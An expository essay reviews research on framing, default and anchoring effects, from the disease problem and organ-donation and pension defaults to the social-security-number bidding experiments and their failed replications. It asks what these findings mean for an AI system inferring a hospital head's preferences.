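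Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In Many Labs, a 2014 project in which 36 teams repeated well-known experiments, the disease problem gave a d of 0.60. Gaines puts this at 53 to 67 percent of the original effect. Because the project counted every team's result, selective publication cannot have inflated the 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, run during the COVID pandemic, gave 0.61 on a similar measure.

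One pandemic study did not find the effect. In September and October 2020, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans to imagine setting the rules for reopening their state. In the scenario, lifting every restriction would cause 600 deaths a week. One way of loosening the rules would save 200 of those people for certain, and the other would have a one-third chance of saving all 600. The share choosing the certain option differed by about 5 percentage points between the wordings, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

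Gaines's data are weak evidence against the idea that a real epidemic reduces framing effects by making people take the question seriously. The gap was about 20 points among people who knew someone who had died of COVID and about 6 points among those who did not, but the first group was too small for the result to be reliable. Gaines also compared his study with 11 other estimates from 2020, most of which were at least as large as the Many Labs result. His wording differed from the original in one way that might matter, because the version about lives saved repeated the figure of 600 and so made the deaths easier to work out.

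### One person, both descriptions

Giving different people different versions shows that wording matters, but not how any one person would handle the conflict. The hospital head's AI system could try to avoid the problem by giving her both descriptions in one sentence. In 2001, the political scientist James Druckman described the certain programme to one group as saving 200 people and letting 400 die. Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappeared in this group, whose choices split about evenly.

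An even split may not be people's real opinion, free of framing. Gaines also included a version with both descriptions, and his respondents chose the certain option more often in that version than in either of the others. If a combined description simply revealed the underlying preference, its result should fall between the other two, so it seems to be a third frame. Some economists instead try to calculate the underlying preference from pairs of figures like 72 and 22 percent.

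Tversky and Kahneman also gave one group of people two descriptions of the same bets, as separate questions. In the first, a player has a 25 percent chance of reaching the second stage of a game and must choose in advance between a sure $30 and an 80 percent chance of $45 at that stage. In the second, the player chooses between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. The options are the same in both, because 80 percent of 25 percent is 20 percent. The two-stage version makes the $30 feel certain, although the player will probably not reach the second stage.

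Of the 205 people who answered both questions, 104 ranked the same two options differently when the description changed. Of these, 83 took the $30 in the two-stage version and the chance of $45 in the plain one, as the wording encouraged, while 21 did the opposite. People who were just careless would have split more evenly. Nobody told the participants that the two versions were equivalent, so the result doesn't show what they would have said on reflection.

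### Whether the two wordings mean the same thing

All of this depends on the descriptions being equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. If so, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, and people are right to treat it differently.

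Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58 percent chose the certain programme when it was described as saving lives and 26 percent when it was described as letting people die. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent. The effect had halved, but with only about 38 readers per version, that could have been chance. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with "exactly" and about 98 readers per version, and still found a strong framing effect, which they reported in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also includes "exactly" when he gives the problem to his classes. Among his 250 students over two years, 63 percent chose the certain programme when it saved 200 people and 25 percent when it let 400 die. Mandel published a reply, but on these figures his reading accounts for little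 of the effect.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, make a broader objection. Two sentences can be logically equivalent, each true whenever the other is, and still tell a listener different things, because speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other. Someone is more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full a moment ago. They therefore propose a stricter test, information equivalence, which two frames pass only if the speaker's choice of frame tells the listener nothing relevant to the listener's decision.

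Suppose a surgeon favours half of the operations she describes. She quotes the survival rate for 80 percent of the operations she favours and 40 percent of the others, and quotes the death rate for the rest. When a patient hears a survival rate, the chance that the surgeon favours the operation rises from 50 percent to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67 percent. When he hears a death rate, it falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25 percent. A patient who accepts in the first case and refuses in the second might be reasoning well, and his preferences could be stable, because his evidence differs between the two cases.

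This explanation works best when the frame describes a single quality, such as the leanness of meat or the success rate of an operation. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, an earlier paper by Sher and McKenzie, reports evidence that speakers tend to mention whatever has increased from its usual level. The frame in the hospital head's decision also describes a single quality, so she could be treating the wording as advice, which would be unwise if the system picked the wording to get her approval. Sher and McKenzie say it is less clear how much information the frame conveys in choices between a certain and a risky option, such as the disease problem.

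### Knowing that two descriptions fit one act

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions while knowing that both are true of it. In his example from Greek tragedy, which Kühberger discusses, Agamemnon's fleet cannot sail unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

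Agamemnon isn't confused, because each description brings out a real reason and neither reason cancels the other. Bermúdez thinks a complicated response can be right when the situation is complicated. He doesn't extend this defence to the standard experiments, where people usually fail to notice that the options are equivalent and revise their choices when told. Kühberger is also doubtful, and says it would be harder to justify different preferences for a project with a 70 percent chance of success and one with a 30 percent chance of failure.

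The hospital head could face a conflict like Agamemnon's. Moving patients to a newer operation might give them the best treatment available and also let surgeons practise on them. If she approves of the plan when it is described as the best treatment but objects when it is described as practice for surgeons, more facts won't help, since she already has them all. She may not have decided how to weigh the two considerations, and the description may stop mattering once she does. Until then, what she approves of isn't settled, and the order in which she considers the two descriptions may affect what she decides.

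### Moral judgments in 146 experiments

People might hold judgments about right and wrong more firmly than preferences between programmes. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment presented a moral problem in positive terms, such as lives saved, or negative terms, such as lives lost. When different people saw each version, the average effect was a d of 0.50. The effect was nearly as large for problems that didn't involve a risk to life (0.43) as for those that did (0.51).

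When the same people saw both versions, the average was 0.67. The first figure divides the gap by how much people differ from one another, while this one divides it by how much individuals differ in their reaction to the change of wording. The two are therefore not comparable, and the higher figure doesn't mean that seeing both versions makes framing effects stronger. It does show that the effects persist when people see both. Only 19 of the 109 articles used this design. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers need it to find out how far framing affects moral judgment, and used it to test four types of moral framing effect.

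McDonald and colleagues also found signs that journals had published the successful experiments and left out others. When they estimated the missing results and added them in, the effect fell from 0.50 to 0.22. That correction may go too far, because about 85 percent of the effects in their main comparison came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, and Many Labs found an effect of 0.60 for the disease problem with no selective publication. Because the disease problem dominates the data, the pooled figure is also much weaker evidence about other moral questions.

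### Philosophers asked to reflect

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether careful thought by trained people removes the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of them to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case", and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long as the others.

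Everyone answered two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One problem was worded in lives saved and the other in deaths. On the first problem they saw, 79 percent of philosophers chose the risky option when it was worded in deaths, and 32 percent when it was worded in lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. The effect was no smaller for those told to reflect, or for the philosophers who said they were experts on framing effects.

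The philosophers' results also count against the objections about meaning. Most of them said they already knew about framing effects, so they had good reason to read the numbers as exact and to see the wording as part of an experiment, not as a hint. Both groups also split more evenly on a wording when it came second than when it came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that if "200 will be saved" meant "at least 200", the position of the question should not matter. It probably mattered because some people tried to be consistent with their first answer, in which case their final position would depend on which wording they saw first.

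The same participants judged versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In Switch, a person diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one. In Push, he shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path. People rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. The share of people who rated the two acts as morally equal was 24 percent when Switch came first and 45 percent when it came second.

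Reflection made people less likely to rate their two trolley cases as equal (39 percent of those told to reflect did so, against 54 percent of the others), but the order of the cases affected both groups about equally. Philosophers who specialised in ethics seemed, if anything, more affected by the order than other philosophers, though that difference could be chance. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, says that later research has confirmed such findings.

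The philosophers' general principles were steadier. When asked whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, 59 percent of those who saw Switch first said yes, compared with 62 percent of those who saw it second. But in an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order of the cases shifted philosophers' answers to this question by 16 points, so the evidence is mixed. A minute or two with an online questionnaire also isn't enough for reflective endorsement. Nobody showed the participants the same problem in both wordings and asked them to settle on an answer.

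### How many judgments would change

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on both the meta-analysis and the study with Rehren, has long argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without supporting arguments. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) replies that the effects are real but that most judgments would stay the same if the framing changed.

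In one experiment, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When people first read that the buyer was a stranger and later that she was a friend, 88 percent judged the lie to a friend to be worse. When they read about the friend first, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton takes the 22-point gap to mean that 22 percent of people would have judged differently in the other order, and 78 percent would not. Across the studies that found an effect, an average of 80 percent would have kept their judgment. Most of these studies changed the order of the cases, not the wording. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because it asks for a choice, not a moral judgment. By the same method, only 50 percent of people would have kept their choice in that problem.

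McDonald and colleagues object that a gap between groups gives only the minimum chance that any particular person would change her mind. If the order pushes people in opposite directions, the changes cancel out in the totals. In the car experiment, the share who would have changed their minds could be anywhere from 22 to 46 percent.

Demaree-Cotton also warns that several frames may act on a judgment at once. If three frames worked independently and each left 80 percent of judgments unchanged, only 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would stay the same under all three. Nobody had yet studied whether frames combine in this way.

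The size of the effect also varies widely around the average, depending on the judgment. Outside ethics, framing effects shrink or vanish when people feel strongly about an issue, such as abortion, or when it concerns them personally. Demaree-Cotton expects the same of clear moral cases, such as the wrongness of torturing a child, and notes that most experiments use dilemmas chosen because they are hard. The trolley results fit this expectation, since people's view of pushing the hiker hardly changed with the wording. The hospital head's refusal to let patients die for no reason is probably just as firm. Her choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average number of survivors is much more like the cases where wording has the most effect.

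## Default options in organ donation and retirement saving

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing, such as a pre-ticked box. It is another kind of frame, so if switching is easy, someone with a definite preference should end up with the same option whatever the default is. People who keep a default may also never have considered the question, a difficulty that doesn't arise with the bets or the disease problem.

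### Consent to organ donation

Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, describe an online experiment that they first published in 2003. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and choosing whether to be an organ donor. One group read that residents were not donors by default, a second read that they were, and both could confirm or change this status with a click. A third group had no default and had to choose. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the experiment with a much larger American sample, in which 1,446 people answered the original version of the question.

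| Form | Agreed to donate, 2003 | Agreed to donate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in (not a donor unless you change it) | 42% | 62.5% |
| No default | 79% | 69.7% |
| Opt-out (a donor unless you change it) | 82% | 73.5% |

In the 2003 results, the group with no default answered almost exactly like the opt-out group. This would fit the mistake reading if about four people in five want to donate and only the opt-in form distorts their answers. But with only about 54 people per form, each figure could be off by around 11 percentage points. In the replication, the gap between opt-in and opt-out shrank from 40 points to 11, and the figure for no default fell between the other two, though still closer to opt-out.

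Johnson and Goldstein argue that people construct a preference about organ donation when they are asked for it. Yet when they describe the errors each policy could lead to, Johnson and Goldstein treat the 79 percent who agreed to donate on the form without a default as the share of people who intend to be donors. If people had no settled preference beforehand, that form is just a third way of asking, with the advantage that nobody can answer it by doing nothing.

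The gap is much larger in real registers. Johnson and Goldstein found that consent rates in European opt-out countries were nearly 60 percentage points higher than in opt-in countries, with no overlap. The difference in donations was much smaller. After they controlled for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, opt-out countries had 16.4 donors per million people and opt-in countries had 14.1. Donation often requires the family's agreement, and *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many. An opt-out register counts everyone who hasn't objected as consenting, including people who have never thought about it.

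Chandrashekar and colleagues also tried to repeat a 2002 experiment by Johnson and two co-authors, about whether people wanted to hear of future health surveys. About 61 percent agreed under both opt-in and opt-out, so the default made no overall difference, but the wording had a large effect. About 92 percent agreed when the form read "Notify me", but only 29 percent agreed when it read "Do NOT notify me" and they had to answer no to be notified. When the offer was information about organ donation, the effect was reversed, and 25 percent agreed under the positive wording and 65 percent under the negative. Many people probably missed the "NOT" and answered yes to surveys and no to information, whichever version they saw. If so, the wording effect came from misreading the form and is weak evidence of their preferences.

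### Automatic enrolment in pensions

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed the default in its 401(k), a workplace pension account. Before April 1998, employees had to sign up. The company then began enrolling new employees automatically, putting 3 percent of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. These employees could leave the plan, change the rate or pick other funds at any time.

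Among employees who had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, participation was 37 percent under the old system and 86 percent under the new one. Of the new employees, 61 percent kept exactly the default arrangement, contributing 3 percent of pay, all of it to the money market fund. Only 1 percent of earlier employees had chosen that combination. The default also lowered the contributions of some people who would have saved anyway. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12 percent of the new employees contributed 3 percent but would otherwise have joined the plan at a different rate.

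Madrian and Shea think most of the new participants wanted to be in the plan. Nearly everyone who left did so in the first month, and participation then stayed at around 85 percent. People also tended to join over the years under the old system. The evidence that participants wanted the 3 percent rate or the money market fund is much weaker, because the share who still had the default arrangement fell from 92 percent to 57 percent over 15 months.

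### How much of the extra saving lasts

*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001), a later study of automatic enrolment, found that half of participants still had the default contribution rate and fund after three years. Total savings barely changed on average, because the low default rate and cautious fund roughly cancelled the gain from higher participation.

In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues followed employees at nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. An estimate based on the first year, as in early studies, suggests that these policies raised saving by 2.6 percent of income, while the full calculation gives 0.6 percent.

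Part of the difference comes from people leaving their jobs. Some lose employer contributions because they leave too early, and departing employees cash out 42 percent of their balances. People's own decisions also narrow the gap. Employees who had to sign up raised their contributions faster than those the company had enrolled. In a sample of 21 companies, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first automatic increase and 29 percent the third.

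*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) likewise found that, in more than 100 American plans, the gains were smaller after 36 months than after 12. This is roughly what one would expect if people have some idea of how much they want to save but take years to act on it, and it is harder to reconcile with the view that the default creates a lasting taste for saving.

### Effort and delay

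A person can have a fixed preference and still keep the default because switching is too much trouble. Choukhmane estimates that employees behave as if switching costs about $250. Suppose a worker would ideally save 6 percent of her pay, and saving at any other rate costs her $20 times the square of the difference in percentage points. She switches only if keeping the default would cost her more than $250.

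| Default rate | Cost of keeping it | What she does | Rate she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 × 6² = $720 | Switches | 6% |
| 3% | 20 × 3² = $180 | Keeps it | 3% |
| 8% | 20 × 2² = $80 | Keeps it | 8% |

Her preference is the same in every row, but she ends up with three different rates. If the company required her to fill in the form, she would choose 6 percent every time.

Delay can keep her at the default even when switching is worthwhile. With a default of 2 percent, staying would cost her $320. But if she gives future gains only half the weight of today's trouble, the $320 feels like $160, so she puts the form off until tomorrow, then does the same again the next day. Economists call this tendency present bias. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) tested several explanations for the default effect with employees in Afghanistan, where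 automatic enrolment in a savings account raised participation by 40 percentage points. They concluded that the effect came largely from present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans.

Effort and delay affect what people do without changing what they want. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a survey in which 68 percent of employees felt they saved too little. Only 24 percent planned to save more, and 3 percent did so. Some people don't know that they have been enrolled by default. When Germany automatically enrolled low-income employees in its public pension system, participation rose by 23 percentage points, even though most people opted out. In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found a stronger effect among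 people who didn't know whether they were enrolled.

The hospital head's AI system would learn little from her silence if it carried out every plan she hadn't rejected by Friday. She might approve of a plan, dislike it but not enough to reply, or have forgotten to read it.

### The default as advice

People may also keep a default because they take it as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea found good evidence of this among employees who had joined the company before automatic enrolment and so had to choose their own funds. Those who signed up for the retirement plan after the company made the money market fund the default for newcomers were much more likely to choose it than those who had signed up earlier. Effort and delay don't explain this difference, because both groups had to pick a fund.

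When a person takes a default as advice, it changes her beliefs about how best to get what she wants, such as a comfortable retirement, but her aims can stay the same. This also happens with the patient who treats a surgeon's choice of wording as a hint. Following the default is sensible if the company chose the fund with her interests in mind, but less sensible if it chose the fund to avoid complaints.

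### The default as a reference point

The default can also determine what counts as a gain and what counts as a loss. Johnson and Goldstein report that people often associate donation with the satisfaction of helping others, but also with the unpleasant thought of a body no longer intact. Suppose someone values the satisfaction and being free of that thought at 10 each, but feels losses twice as strongly as gains. If she isn't a donor, signing up means gaining the satisfaction, worth 10, and losing her freedom from the thought, which feels like losing 20. If she is already a donor, leaving the register swaps the gain and the loss, but the amounts are the same. She keeps the default in both cases, even if switching takes no effort.

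In experiments in 1988, Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave people imaginary decisions in which switching was free. People still favoured whichever option the question described as the current one. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of these decisions and found the same bias in three.

A reference point, unlike effort, affects how attractive the options seem. It changes what a person wants only if she would stand by giving losses extra weight after thinking about it. In that case, her preference depends on whether she is already a donor.

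### Query theory

Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, explains how a default could help to construct a preference. According to the theory, people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, and the default influences which one they ask first. A registered donor first thinks of reasons to remain one, while a non-donor first thinks of reasons not to sign up. These make it harder to think of opposing reasons, so each person ends up with a better case for the default.

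If this is right, making people consider the alternative first should weaken the effect. Isaac Dinner, Johnson and others tested this in 2011 with a choice between two types of light bulb, and the effect did weaken. Of the four mechanisms, this one bears most directly on what people want, because they form their preference from the reasons they think of. It also means a person can think the matter through sincerely and still reach a conclusion that depends on the form.

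### Effect sizes and publication bias

In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants and found an average effect size (d) of 0.68. The effects varied widely and were stronger in consumer decisions than in environmental ones. In the organ donation replication, the odds of agreeing were 1.67 times as high under opt-out as under opt-in, compared with 5.93 times as high in the original experiment. The replication's result converts to a d of about 0.28, which is smaller than the pooled average.

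Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 400 effects from studies of all kinds of nudges and found an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.43. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data, correcting for unpublished failures, and estimated 0.04. That average covers very different methods, such as reminders and simpler labels, so it doesn't show that defaults have almost no effect. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, the corrected estimate was higher but too uncertain to show whether such changes work.

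Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by examining the full records of two American organisations that run nudge trials for governments. These trials raised the behaviour they targeted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. As Choi and colleagues (2024) note, selective publication accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the difference, but the comparison left out nudges that change a default.

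Selective publication is therefore a good reason to doubt the average of 0.68, but it does not explain well why participation more than doubled at the company Madrian and Shea studied, or why it rose by 40 percentage points in Afghanistan. The doubts about pension defaults mainly concern how much saving they add in the long run.

### Requiring an active choice

An employer can avoid setting a default by requiring employees to choose. Carroll, Choi and colleagues found in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* that when new employees had to decide about a 401(k), initial enrollment was 28 percentage points higher than under a standard opt-in system. Their saving rates after three months were similar to those that employees under the opt-in system took thirty months to reach. This is strong evidence that many people who don't sign up are putting off something they want to do. It also suggests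 that an active choice can reveal a preference that the default had hidden.

Requiring people to choose works less well when they have no preference to report. When Virginia required residents to choose whether to be organ donors, more than 24 percent declined to state a preference. Johnson and Goldstein see this as a sign that forming a preference takes effort. Their own experiment offered only yes and no, so undecided participants had to pick one.

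### Whether people approve afterwards

Some researchers have told people about the default and given them a chance to change their minds. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three versions of an advance directive, a form that records what care a person wants if they become too ill to say. One version had comfort-oriented care already ticked, another had life-extending care ticked, and the third was blank. According to GeriPal, a blog on geriatric and palliative care, nearly 80 percent chose comfort when it was already ticked, 61 percent chose it on the blank form, and 43 percent chose it when they had to cross out life-extending care. Unlike in the organ donation experiment, the result for the form without a default was about halfway between the other two, so it gives no reason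 to think that only one of the defaults distorted people's answers.

The researchers then explained the experiment, and only about 2 percent of patients changed their answer. If the life-extending form had simply led patients away from a fixed preference, about one in five of those who received it should have switched to comfort care. Patients were highly satisfied with all three forms, so the forms did about equally well on a common test of a nudge, which is whether it leaves people better off as they themselves judge it. However, the groups were small, and very ill people may not want to reopen such a decision. In another study, *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, 66 percent of Chinese patients with advanced cancer chose life-extending care when that option was already ticked, compared with 33 percent when comfort care was ticked.

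In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) went further and had people complete the form a second time, with nothing ticked. The participants, mostly well educated and about 50 on average, filled in an imaginary advance directive covering five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Those who learned about the default only after completing the first form favoured comfort in 47 percent of their answers when that option was already ticked, and in 30 percent when life-extending treatment was. The researchers then told them that other participants had received the opposite default. On the blank form, the figures for the same two groups were 47 and 36 percent.

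About two-thirds of the gap therefore remained. Advice can't explain this, because participants knew that half the forms recommended the opposite. Effort is a weak explanation, since they had to fill in the second form anyway. They may have kept thinking of the reasons the first form brought to mind, or wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers.

Their overall goal hardly changed. Between 76 and 82 percent preferred comfort to a longer life, whichever form they had and whenever they learned about the default. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these participants had firmer views than the seriously ill patients, whose overall goal did change with the form. But a doctor who knew that a patient firmly wanted comfort would still have to decide about dialysis, and the patient's answer about dialysis depended partly on which box had been ticked in advance.

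## Prices set by an arbitrary number

A number mentioned before a question can pull people's answers towards it, even though, unlike a default, it isn't an answer they can simply keep. This effect is called anchoring. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it stopped at, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 45 percent among people who saw 65 and 25 percent among people who saw 10. Those people were guessing at a fact they didn't know, but the most a person would pay for a bottle of wine is supposed to depend on her own tastes, so a random number shouldn't change it.

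### Bids that followed social security numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The second answer was subject to the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak rule, which rewards people for stating their true maximum.

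| Product | Average bid, lowest fifth of digits | Average bid, highest fifth of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, but the pattern held for all six products. Nearly all the students still bid more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one.

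Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman would consider anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. Because $25 is within her range for the average wine, her tastes don't determine whether she would buy it at that price. If she says yes, for whatever reason, her answer becomes a precedent: the rare wine must now be worth more than $25 to her, and she will bid accordingly. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the general level of her prices is arbitrary while the differences between them are orderly.

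### A noise people had already heard

Students bidding for wine might have been guessing at its quality or shop price. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price and which people could hear before pricing it. Their 132 participants, mostly students, listened to it for 30 seconds. One group considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and a third was given no figure. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, pricing each length three times.

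The group that had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 44 cents in the group with no figure. The gap did not close over the nine rounds, although people kept hearing the noise. All three groups asked for more money to hear longer noises, and in the same proportions.

In another experiment, 90 students priced noises ten times as long, for payments of several dollars. Those with high social security digits asked for $5.76 on average, and those with low digits asked for $3.55. The order of the noises also mattered. Students who began with the 600-second noise asked for $5.16 to hear it, and later asked for $2.01 for the 100-second noise. Students who began with the 100-second noise asked for $3.78, not much less than $5.16 for a sixth of the time, and later asked for $7.15 for the 600-second noise. Both groups wanted more for a longer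 noise, but how much more depended on which noise they had priced first.

The first number also outlasted later ones. Ariely and colleagues played 44 students three different noises, and before each price asked about a new sum:

| Sums considered, in order | First noise | Second noise | Third noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¢, 50¢, 90¢ | 34¢ | 44¢ | 45¢ |
| 90¢, 50¢, 10¢ | 73¢ | 63¢ | 63¢ |

Just before pricing the third noise, the students in the top row considered 90 cents and those in the bottom row considered 10 cents, yet the students in the bottom row still asked for more. Ariely and colleagues take this as evidence that people weren't treating the sums as information, because if they had been, the latest sum should have affected their prices as much as the first.

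Bidding in a market did not remove the effect of the arbitrary number. Another 53 students considered either 10 cents or $1 as payment for hearing the noise, then bid in groups of six to eight on how much they would need to be paid to hear it. Bids drew closer together within each group, so any one market would have looked as if it was settling on a price. But the average payment was 8 cents in the groups that had considered 10 cents and 59 cents in the groups that had considered $1.

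### Two consistent people who agree on no price

Suppose Anna first considers 10 cents for the noise and Ben first considers 50 cents. They then name these prices:

| Length of noise | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20¢ | 32¢ |
| 30 seconds | 35¢ | 56¢ |
| 60 seconds | 50¢ | 80¢ |

Anna and Ben each ask for more money for a longer noise and give the same prices when asked again. Each would refuse 5 cents less than their price and accept 5 cents more, which the computer in the original experiment checked after every price. Neither has circular preferences. But if someone offers 65 cents for the 60-second noise, Anna will accept and Ben will refuse.

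Ben may simply hate noise more than Anna does. But suppose that chance decided who got which opening question, and that Ben would have given Anna's prices if he had got hers. Each price is then the product of two parts:

price = k × g(length)

For both Anna and Ben, g is 1 for 10 seconds, 1.75 for 30 and 2.5 for 60. The opening question sets the level, k, which is 20 cents for Anna and 32 cents for Ben. A consistency check compares a person's prices with one another, so k cancels. Anna's price for the longest noise is 50/20 = 2.5 times her price for the shortest, and Ben's is 80/32 = 2.5 times his. With more such checks, an observer would become surer of g but learn nothing about where k came from.

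Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a preference existed before the first question. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembers all her earlier choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, whatever her first choice was based on. They also cite the economist Gary Becker, who showed in 1962 that shoppers choosing at random from what they can afford would still buy less of a product when its price rose, because the higher price leaves them fewer ways to buy a lot of it. Consistent ratings of AI answers are likewise weak evidence that the annotators had preferences before they were asked.

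Asking again after a few weeks is a better check, but it can fail in the same way. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* (Yoon and Fong, 2019), students considered buying six products at a random price and then stated the most they would pay. The random price still affected their bids four or eight weeks later, though less than at first. In a second experiment, the random price affected students who first bid a week after considering it about as much as it affected those who bid straight away, so a wish to stick to an earlier bid can't explain why the effect lasted. In a third, considering a low or middling random price made students' answers more stable: they changed their bids less over the following week than students who had considered no random price.

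A better test is to assign people different opening questions at random and compare the level of their answers. If the level is the same across the groups, the opening question did not set it.

### What the number left alone

The high and low digits did not change how annoying the 90 students found the noise when they ranked it against events such as missing a bus or having a blood test. In the experiment with three noises, the opening sum also did not clearly affect whether students preferred hearing the noise again or having a finger squeezed in a vise, though with 44 students only a large difference would have shown up. The students may therefore have known how bad the noise was and lacked only a rate for converting it into money. People in the survey about causes of death seem to have lacked such a rate too.

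Arbitrary numbers also affect choices that don't involve money. Ariely and colleagues offered 59 people a choice between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise. Those who first considered one minute of noise as the alternative to a medium-sized drink would later put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid drinking, compared with 162 seconds for those who first considered three minutes. Both groups would put up with more noise to avoid a larger drink.

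The hospital head has to make trade-offs of this kind. She may be certain that complications are worse than delays, and that two complications are worse than one, without knowing how many extra weeks of waiting she would accept to prevent one complication. If the system first asks whether she would accept two weeks, her later answers could be perfectly consistent with each other but based on the rate the system suggested.

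### Later experiments found much less

In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis reported a similar test at the University of California, Los Angeles, using a random number from a computer instead of social security digits. Among 78 students who stated buying prices, those with the lowest numbers bid $31 for a cordless keyboard and those with the highest bid $28. In the original experiment, the figures were $16 and $56.

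Another 79 students stated selling prices. Those with the highest numbers asked 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as those with the lowest for five of the products, and 2.9 times as much for a financial calculator. The calculator result was probably luck, because buyers with high numbers bid less for it. Fudenberg and colleagues found no effect among 108 students who priced simple lotteries. They still think anchoring is real, because all six ratios among the sellers were above 1, but they judge the effect to be small.

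The experiments with noise have held up little better. In a 2014 paper, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the 10-cent and 50-cent version with 116 people. The high group asked for about 29 percent more than the low group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap in the original was 50 percent. Tufano also tried an opening price on people who were naming their price for drinking an unpleasant liquid, and it had no effect.

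*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports the largest single test with an obviously random number. In it, 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between 0 and 9.90 euros. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then stated the least they would take. Those with high rolls asked for 6.07 euros on average, and those with low rolls asked for 5.79. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the selling price by about 2 cents, and an effect of more than 14 cents per euro is unlikely given the data.

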